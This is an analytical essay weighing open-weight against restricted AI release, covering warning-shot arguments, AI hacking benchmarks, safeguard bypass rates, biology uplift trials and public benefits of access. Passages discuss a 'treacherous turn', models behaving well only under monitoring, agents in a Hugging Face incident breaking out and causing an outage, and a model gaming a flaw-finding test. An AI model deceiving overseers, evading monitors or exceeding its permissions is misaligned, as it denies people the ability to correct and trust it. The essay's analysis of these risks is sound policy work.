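Vetted access could have solved the same problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. OpenAI added the company to its Trusted Access programme afterwards. But many victims don't know they will need such access until they are under attack, when there is no time to apply. An open-weight model was useful here because nobody had to approve its use.

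### Scott Alexander's test

In August 2026 Scott Alexander suggested that people who worry about AI, because their influence is limited, should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face incident all show that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but is eager to act, sometimes too eager, once one has happened.

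By this test, hacking with open-weight models does not justify acting early. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day. If AI makes hacking much worse, the damage may reach billions of dollars, and the government will then panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapses. Or defenders may cope, and an early ban would have been a mistake.

He is more worried about biological attacks but reaches the same conclusion. Most would-be bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll of the attacks by individuals and groups listed on Wikipedia is zero. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax letter campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects that to be enough to prompt a ban.

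A takeover by superintelligent AI, by contrast, might come without a smaller disaster first. An intelligent enemy hides its plans until it is ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, and Alexander expects a superintelligence to judge the moment better than Japan did. Because learning to make AI trustworthy could also take years, this is the risk he would act on now.

Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten that it sounds callous to accept deaths from anthrax. His argument is partly tactical, because he thinks a campaign against open weights would fail and use up goodwill that safety advocates need for other things. Someone who could easily get a sensible rule such as mandatory screening of DNA orders adopted would have no reason to wait for the first death.

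He also concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI goes from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. If serious attempts happen once every two years on average and AI crosses this gap in one year, the chance of no attempt in that year, and so of no warning, is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If they became four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14%, which is still a large risk to take with an engineered pandemic. He also replies that hacking alone will alarm people enough, but this assumes that a government frightened by hackers will also act against biological threats.

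Even if the warning comes, investigators would have to discover that the attacker had used AI, and with an open-weight model no company would have a record of the conversations. The ban would also come too late to stop people from using the model that helped with the first attack. That might not matter much if the model could only double an attacker's effectiveness, but it would matter a great deal if AI had advanced faster than the government responded.

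### Why loss of control may give no warning

Experience with AI is a good guide to the future only if systems keep behaving as they do now. This is usually true of ordinary faults. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand uses on average, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 uses is less than 1 in 20,000. A clean record over 10,000 uses is therefore strong evidence that the mistake happens less often than once in a thousand uses.

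Learning from small accidents fails for a system that behaves well only because misbehaving would not succeed. An employee who plans to steal but knows that someone checks the accounts will be honest for as long as the checks last, and may be promoted for it. Bostrom calls the AI version a "treacherous turn". A system with goals that people would reject has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because people would otherwise retrain it or turn it off, and a reason to stop once they no longer can.

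Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is treacherous. A treacherous model and a trustworthy one would behave the same way for now, so after a year of perfect behaviour the chance is still 10%. Wide release doesn't help us distinguish them, because a billion good conversations are no more informative than one. It could even do harm, since people may give the model more responsibility because of its good record.

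A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test, or only where it expects monitoring. OpenAI's hundredfold difference shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on its surroundings. The ChatGPT version had additional instructions and controls, so the difference isn't evidence of deceit. But people who had used that version for months would have learned almost nothing about what the same model might do without those instructions and controls.

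The Hugging Face incident is also some evidence against Alexander's view that loss of control will come without small disasters. The agents caused an outage, got in one another's way, and wrote down what they were doing in words that a monitor could have flagged. If AI improves gradually, many more systems may be able to escape but be too clumsy to hide it, and people could learn a lot from them. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment seems strongest here, although people can learn this in closed tests, without a billion users.

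How long such warnings continue depends partly on how developers respond to them. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to stay within their permissions. This may teach them not to break in, or it may teach them to avoid only the kinds of break-in that OpenAI's monitors recognise. After a year without incidents, it would be hard to tell which from the models' behaviour alone.

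## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Someone who learns that a web server has a flaw can repair it or break in through it, and the same AI model will help with either. A warning about the flaw helps defenders only if they can act on it before attackers do. The companies that signed the open-weights letter expect defenders to come out ahead if everyone has strong models. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to come out ahead. The answer may depend on what people are defending.

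### What decides the balance

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends heavily on how fast each can act. Suppose a company publishes a fix for a flaw in software that 10,000 organisations run, and each week half of those still exposed install it. An attacker who studies the fix and takes four weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw will find 625 organisations still exposed. If an AI model does that work in a day, the attacker will find about 9,000. Giving the defenders the same model changes little here, because they already have the fix and need to install it faster.

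Defenders also have more to protect. If a hospital has 200 computers and each has a 99% chance of being up to date, there is about an 87% chance that at least one is out of date, and an attacker needs only one to get in. Getting further is harder, because a well-run hospital also has alarms and locked-off systems, and the defenders need to notice only one of the intruder's mistakes.

Defenders do best when they can copy a defence easily. A programmer writes a software fix once, and it can then reach every user at almost no cost. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to Anthropic, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of people. Mozilla rated 14 of the flaws as highly severe, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. Vaccines are much harder to copy because somebody has to manufacture and inject every dose, while the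 virus makes its own copies.

Wide access matters most to people who would otherwise have no model as good. A large bank can get vetted access to a strong model, and a government's hackers may have their own. So the question is mainly whether wide access helps smaller defenders, such as a town council or a volunteer programmer, more than smaller attackers, such as a criminal gang.

### The capability gap in hacking

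The time defenders have to prepare depends partly on how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models to measure this gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

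AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. One attack involves about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track, attackers might be able to fix the problem with better software around the model.

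The open models were also cheap. At advertised prices, one full run at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. Low prices also help small companies that want to check their own software.

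Nobody was defending these simulated networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real attack would be harder. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again.

In October, Lee and Barry (2026) published a similar estimate for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The best open-weight model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened since July.

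A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much less an open model can do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would make similar ones.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, repeated much of the jump within five months. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. In part of this training, the model practised finding security flaws.

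Z.ai tested the result on two benchmarks. CyberGym measures whether a model can find and trigger known flaws in a program's code. ExploitBench measures whether it can build working attacks from flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the scores.

| Model | CyberGym (finding flaws) | ExploitBench (exploiting them) |
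|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting flaws. That combination would be good for defenders, who mostly need to find and repair flaws. But it may not last, because GLM's ability to exploit flaws improved quickly. GLM-5.2 had scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench two months earlier, and Z.ai had not been aiming for such a large improvement.

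In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own version of ExploitBench, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview a score of 57.2%. GLM-5.3, at 54.4%, was therefore close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

GLM-5.3 also bears out one of Toner's worries about the adaptation buffer, that somebody might find a way to make an already published model much better at hacking. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another team with enough computing power and practice tasks could have tried to improve it in the same way, without waiting for Z.ai or telling anybody.

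Z.ai delayed publishing the new weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tried the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has written a risk framework with Z.ai, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. This is a good precedent, but two weeks is very short. Open-source maintainers managed about 100 patches a month under Project Glasswing, and at that rate they would have repaired around 50 flaws during the delay.

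Z.ai also added systems that screen requests and monitor what the model does. These can protect the version that Z.ai hosts, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. OpenAI's Greg Brockman responded to the announcement by warning that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September, after the model's weights had come out. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 makes malicious users significantly more able to attack, though they accept that it can help defenders too. Since people can remove the safeguards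 anyway, the model's abilities without them matter more than the exact percentages. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Irregular, a separate security firm, also tested GLM-5.3, which is useful because Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model refused none of the 13 simulated attacks, which were based on real incidents, and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In the successful attacks, GLM-5.3 moved between machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. It still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

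Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In another test, it planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not help it find a flaw that was always there. Closed models do this too, so tests on familiar code may exaggerate how well AI in general finds new flaws.

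Project Glasswing's head start was shorter than Anthropic had planned for. In June, Anthropic expected many similar models within 6 to 12 months, but it says the first had arrived by September. A single similar model is enough for attackers if they can download it.

Z.ai argues that defenders need the model for the same reason. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quotes the company's claim that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offers free scans to open-source projects. GLM-5.2 had also helped Hugging Face after commercial models refused to. But Z.ai could run the scans on its own computers without publishing any weights. The case for publishing them depends on defenders like Hugging Face, who need to work on private data without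 waiting for permission.

### How a repair can help an attacker

Open-source developers often publish a fix in the project's code before the next version reaches users, so attackers can start working out the flaw from the changed lines. Until recently, finding the flaw this way took an expert a lot of time, so most users had updated before many attackers were ready.

In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For six releases of the browser, the model built an attack that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so a criminal could quickly recover the $1,000.

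Closed models can do this too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, and it built working attacks from 8 of them. It did the same with 8 of 21 repairs to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish that source code. Anthropic's public models could also build some attacks, but only with their safeguards off. A criminal who uses a hosted model has to get past such safeguards every time and can lose the account, whereas GLM-5.3 doesn't require an account.

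With access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla repaired 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Each repair protects everyone who installs it, but it also gives attackers a clue to a flaw they can still exploit in copies that haven't been updated.

Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months, partly to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This secrecy protects them less if a model can work out the attack from the fix alone. Mozilla could ship each fix sooner after publishing its code, or keep the code private until the update is ready, though hiding code goes against the usual practice of open-source projects.

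Firefox is also one of the easier programs to protect, because most copies update themselves. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on a scanner, and the maker of an old router may have stopped issuing updates years ago. For such equipment, finding flaws faster could leave people worse off, even if defenders find most of them first.

### What happened in 2026

Figures from the security firm VulnCheck are a useful start for measuring what attackers have done, rather than what laboratory tests suggest they could do. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the firm attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

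If the total number of vulnerabilities doubled while the share that attackers exploited stayed steady, the number exploited also doubled. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities. Either measure can mislead. The share could stay low because AI finds many trivial flaws that no attacker would bother with, so a low share doesn't show how often attackers exploit serious ones. The number exploited doesn't measure damage, since a flaw that lets criminals into one small company counts the same as one that shuts down a thousand hospitals.

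The figures for autumn 2026 are also probably too low, because investigators may take months to discover how someone broke in. They don't separate attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't, or open-weight models from hosted ones. The figures do count against the most alarming prediction, that attackers would exploit a much larger share of flaws as soon as AI could find them, but they don't show whether publishing GLM-5.3 did more good than harm.

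The PHP emergency in October 2026 shows how a race between attackers and defenders can go. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency repairs on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were repaired. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026).

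By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had deliberately left unpatched as decoys, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Defenders seem to have won this race because they found the flaws first and enough of them reacted in time. But the attacks on the decoys suggest that waiting even a week to install the patch was risky, and many small websites have nobody responsible for installing emergency patches.

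Both sides of the access debate can use this case. The researchers found the flaws with models that companies sell through hosted access, so defenders did not need open weights. The researchers were also not part of a central programme that had chosen PHP as a target, which supports making good models available to many security researchers. If attackers had found the same flaws first, users would have had no patch to install.

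There is little public evidence of serious attacks with open-weight models. Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but a month is not long for criminals to build new tools or for victims to trace them.

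The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks open weights are valuable to attackers because of this secrecy. A criminal who uses a hosted model risks leaving a record of methods and targets with the company that runs it, but GLM-5.2 can run on eight data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe expects criminals to start selling one another access to such models, much as they already sell stolen passwords.

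There are some early signs that open models help attackers. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, though an open-source agent can run on a closed model. Attackers have also misused hosted models. Saxe mentions a spying campaign in which AI did much of the work, which Anthropic could document because the attackers had used its service.

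Saxe still doesn't want to restrict access. He thinks attackers now have good enough models whatever anyone does, so defenders should get the best ones quickly, even if some attackers get them too. He points out that defenders had been fixing newly found flaws far faster than attackers exploited them. He wants to spread hosted models that companies monitor around the clock, so his argument supports wide hosted access much better than it supports publishing the next GLM.

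### Why biology may be different

In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei uses biology to explain why he doubts that broad access favours defenders. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if everything went well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. American regulators authorised the first vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast, but Covid had killed more than a million people by then.

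Anyone could be a target of a new virus, and nobody can immunise people overnight the way software can be updated. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation could help defenders a great deal, but giving the public a better AI model does very little to fund them or put them in place.

The main reply, which Scott Alexander also makes, is that biological attacks by groups and individuals have mostly failed. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and trained scientists, released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo and killed nobody. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill with salmonella, all of whom survived. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

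This record is reassuring only if whatever stopped past attackers will also stop future ones. Aum had plenty of money and determination, so its failure suggests that the hard part was practical knowledge. The 2001 letters fit this explanation, because the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If most attackers lack expertise, an AI model might supply some of it. The record also contains too few attempted attacks to be good evidence about the risk of a very rare but enormous disaster.

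### Trials with beginners

Researchers can test whether AI supplies that expertise by giving beginners a task and letting only some of them use a model. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. So far, it has depended heavily on whether the task is on paper or in a laboratory.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked participants to spend up to two days planning how someone might acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model with its safeguards off scored 63%. The margins of error were wide. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter protections.

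*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect on tasks that people can do at a computer. The researchers gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed this comparison. About 90% of the beginners with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so hosted access had not prevented them from getting it.

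The results in a real laboratory were much weaker. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a trial with 153 beginners, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Participants attempted five tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the whole sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

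People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

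This is the best evidence that the need for practical skill still protects us, but so few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a worrying effect. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it more than two thirds of the time. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and much better ones have come out since. A model that can watch someone work and correct mistakes might help more than one that mostly answers typed questions.

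The participants were also all beginners, who may not be the people to worry about most. Someone with a biology degree and some laboratory experience already has part of the practical skill that AI failed to supply. They might gain more from a model's advice than a beginner, or less because they already know most of it. We can't learn which from a trial of beginners alone.

### Tests of altered models

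Developers who plan to publish a model's weights also have to consider what it could do after someone alters it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version it could by training the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its threshold for high risk. The altered version was perhaps slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available.

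OpenAI reasonably concluded that the marginal risk was small. But every developer can make the same comparison with the best model already available. If each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a long series of them can still pass any fixed level of danger. A limit on what a model can do, rather than on how much risk it adds, would avoid this problem.

Public tests of newer open-weight models provide less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI did not check the answers for accuracy or test versions with the safeguards removed. A model that confidently gives wrong advice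 would look dangerous on such a test but be of little use to an attacker.

### Different answers for software and pathogens

For software, wide access to good hosted models seems likely to help defenders more than attackers, at least where updates install automatically. Almost every organisation has software to protect, a central programme will overlook many of them, and one repair can protect millions of people. The case for publishing the weights of the strongest hacking models is weaker, because defenders can get much of the benefit from hosted models and free scans, while published weights give attackers privacy and freedom from safeguards. Delaying publication until defenders have had time to install repairs would shift the balance towards them, though another developer may publish sooner.

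Biological defence has far fewer specialists, and most of them work for laboratories, companies or health agencies that a developer could check. Restricting AI's most dangerous biological abilities to these people would leave out few defenders. Giving those abilities to everyone would add many possible attackers, and it would not speed up vaccines much if factories, clinical trials and distribution cause most of the delay. The laboratory trial suggests that AI models from 2025 did not turn beginners into capable attackers. This is a reason to doubt that such an attack is imminent, but it does not justify publishing a much stronger biology model without testing what it can do once somebody has removed its safeguards.

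## What the public gains from access and what a delay costs

A restriction that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from nurses, students and shopkeepers. How much they lose depends partly on how much AI helps them and on what they use in the meantime, because someone waiting for the newest model can usually keep using an older one.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

OpenAI's products had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, roughly one in seven people alive, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Each month the company has a language model sort a million ChatGPT requests by topic. Rijo (2026) reviews the results in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

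| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Anything related to work (overlaps with the rows above) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The sample leaves out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, anyone under 18, and users who don't let the company train on their data. Work therefore makes up a larger share of total use than the table shows.

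An older model can already do most of this fairly well. Someone who wants an exercise plan or a politer letter to a landlord would hardly notice if a stronger model arrived in June instead of January. People with harder problems would notice. They send few of the requests, but the number of requests doesn't measure the value of the answers, since good advice about a chest pain may matter more than a million pictures.

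### Trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Randomised trials that compare people given AI with people who go without are better evidence of its benefits than heavy use is. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was popular but not good for people.

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer with three years of training instead of a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to read the officer's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of the tool at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers gave it to 52 officers chosen at random and compared their patients with those of 51 officers without it.

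Treatment failed within two weeks for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. But after adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one added. The trial did not show that the tool made patients healthier, and it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

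The tool did improve the officers' work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had it. They also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. But officers fully followed only about a fifth of these warnings, and the experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow them were unjustified. A clinic might therefore gain more by getting its staff to act on good advice from the model it has than by switching to a newer one.

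An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics had more encouraging results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found that officers made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when they had the tool. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and they measured errors rather than whether patients recovered. Fewer errors should lead to better health eventually, but the later trial suggests that the effect over two weeks is small.

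An effect that is small on average can still be very large for a single patient. An officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and, after a prompt from AI Consult, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She told Michigan Public (2026) that it was "something I would have missed on any other day". Agweyu and colleagues note that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on events as rare as deaths and hospital stays. The model cost four cents per patient, and officers who had it prescribed 15 cents less in antibiotics, so it can be worth using even without proof of a large benefit.

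The World Bank tested AI tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria, by randomly choosing secondary school students for six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4 (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). The students' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Their scores on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, rose by 0.31 standard deviations.

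BusinessDay reported this as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. If that refers to the gain of 0.31 standard deviations, an ordinary year must add only 0.15 to 0.2, so the comparison partly reflects how little students usually learn. According to ICTworks, teachers also supplied the opening prompts, helped students as they worked, and led a discussion at the end. Some of the gain probably came from the teachers and the extra hours. De Simone and colleagues write that AI tutoring can have large effects "when designed and used properly".

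The most uncomfortable result for supporters of wide access comes from a study of Kenyan entrepreneurs. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, researchers gave half of 640 entrepreneurs an assistant built on GPT-4 and tracked sales and profits for about two and a half months. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable effect on average. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while it may have made those that had been doing well perform over 15% better.

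Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which advice they followed. Suppose the assistant tells two shopkeepers to advertise more and cut prices. An experienced owner may see that her margins are too thin for a price cut and choose only to advertise, while a struggling one may cut prices and lose money on every sale. If this is what happened, wider access can increase inequality even when everyone gets the same tool for free. Two and a half months is a short time, though, and the owners who did badly may learn.

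### Having AI and having the newest model

All these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which the leading models surpassed long ago. They compared people who had AI with people who did not, so they help measure what someone would lose if AI disappeared. Delaying the next model withholds only its improvement over the best one already available.

Suppose a group of clinics treats 100,000 patients in six months. Its current AI tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the best estimate from the Penda trial, and a new model would prevent seven. Removing the current tool for those six months would cause 500 more failures, while delaying the new model for the same period would cause 200. The harm from the delay is real but much smaller than the total benefit of AI, which supporters of fast release often cite. The new model could also be much better than assumed here, since Agweyu and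 colleagues expect newer versions to reason better.

How much the public loses also depends on whether a policy delays release or slows development. If every model reaches the public six months after it is ready, people in 2030 will have the models of mid-2029, and the gap will never exceed six months. If a rule halves the speed of development, each year they will fall further behind what they could have had. The public could therefore lose much more from a pause in training, such as the one PauseAI wants, than from staged release.

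Many people wait for access anyway because prices are falling. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

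The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter compared with an average of 47%. A task that costs a dollar at launch would cost about 34 cents after three months at the faster rate, or 53 cents at the average rate.

| Time since launch | Price at the early rate | Price at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34 cents | 53 cents |
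| 6 months | 12 cents | 28 cents |
| 9 months | 4 cents | 15 cents |
| 12 months | 1 cent | 8 cents |

The real price probably falls between the last two columns, because the early rate of decline slows. Someone who can pay only a tenth of the launch price would wait six to eleven months even if the company released the model to everyone on the first day. A six-month delay is therefore most noticeable to people who would have paid full price.

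These numbers are rough. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering the companies' losses. If much of it does, prices could rise again.

A delay might also postpone the fall in prices. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company charges extra for a new ability until competitors match it. If one company holds its model back while its rivals keep working, the price of that ability should fall on roughly the same schedule. But if a government holds back every company's models, price competition can't begin until the restriction ends, and everyone, including poorer users, may wait longer for lower prices.

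### When waiting costs lives

Cheaper AI next year doesn't help people who are ill now. If a new model led to a drug that saves 10,000 people a year, and researchers got the model six months late, 5,000 more people would die. This is the strongest argument against delay, and it applies most to models that can make discoveries older ones can't.

But with vetted access, a laboratory can start work on the drug straight away. The delay then causes deaths only to the extent that vetting is slow or excludes people who would have made the discovery. Vetting can also be too slow for defenders who are already under attack, as Hugging Face was in July.

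Government restrictions can also outlast the reason for them. A regulator who approves a dangerous model will face hearings and bad press, while one who holds back a useful model for too long will probably hear no complaints from the patients it would have saved, because neither they nor their families know it could have helped. Officials therefore have a reason to extend a restriction even when ending it would do more good.

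An expiry date on a restriction helps, but it may not be enough to keep the delay short. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. It still formally expires every year, and Parliament renews it. If a planned six-month restriction on a model had a one in five chance of lasting ten years and otherwise ended on time, its average length would be about 29 months, nearly five times as long as planned.

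Among AI models so far, the restrictions on GPT-2 and Fable 5 were temporary, but Anthropic has set no date for giving the public everything Mythos can do. One company would struggle to make a restriction permanent while its rivals are only months behind. A law that binds all of them could last much longer, so the risk that restrictions become permanent is mainly a reason to be careful with laws.

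### People whom a release doesn't reach

When a company releases a model "to everyone", about half the world's people still can't use it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need. Releasing a model immediately rather than six months later would make almost no direct difference to them.

Early in 2026, 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the richer Global North had used a generative AI product, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Income doesn't fully explain the differences between countries, since the figure was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States.

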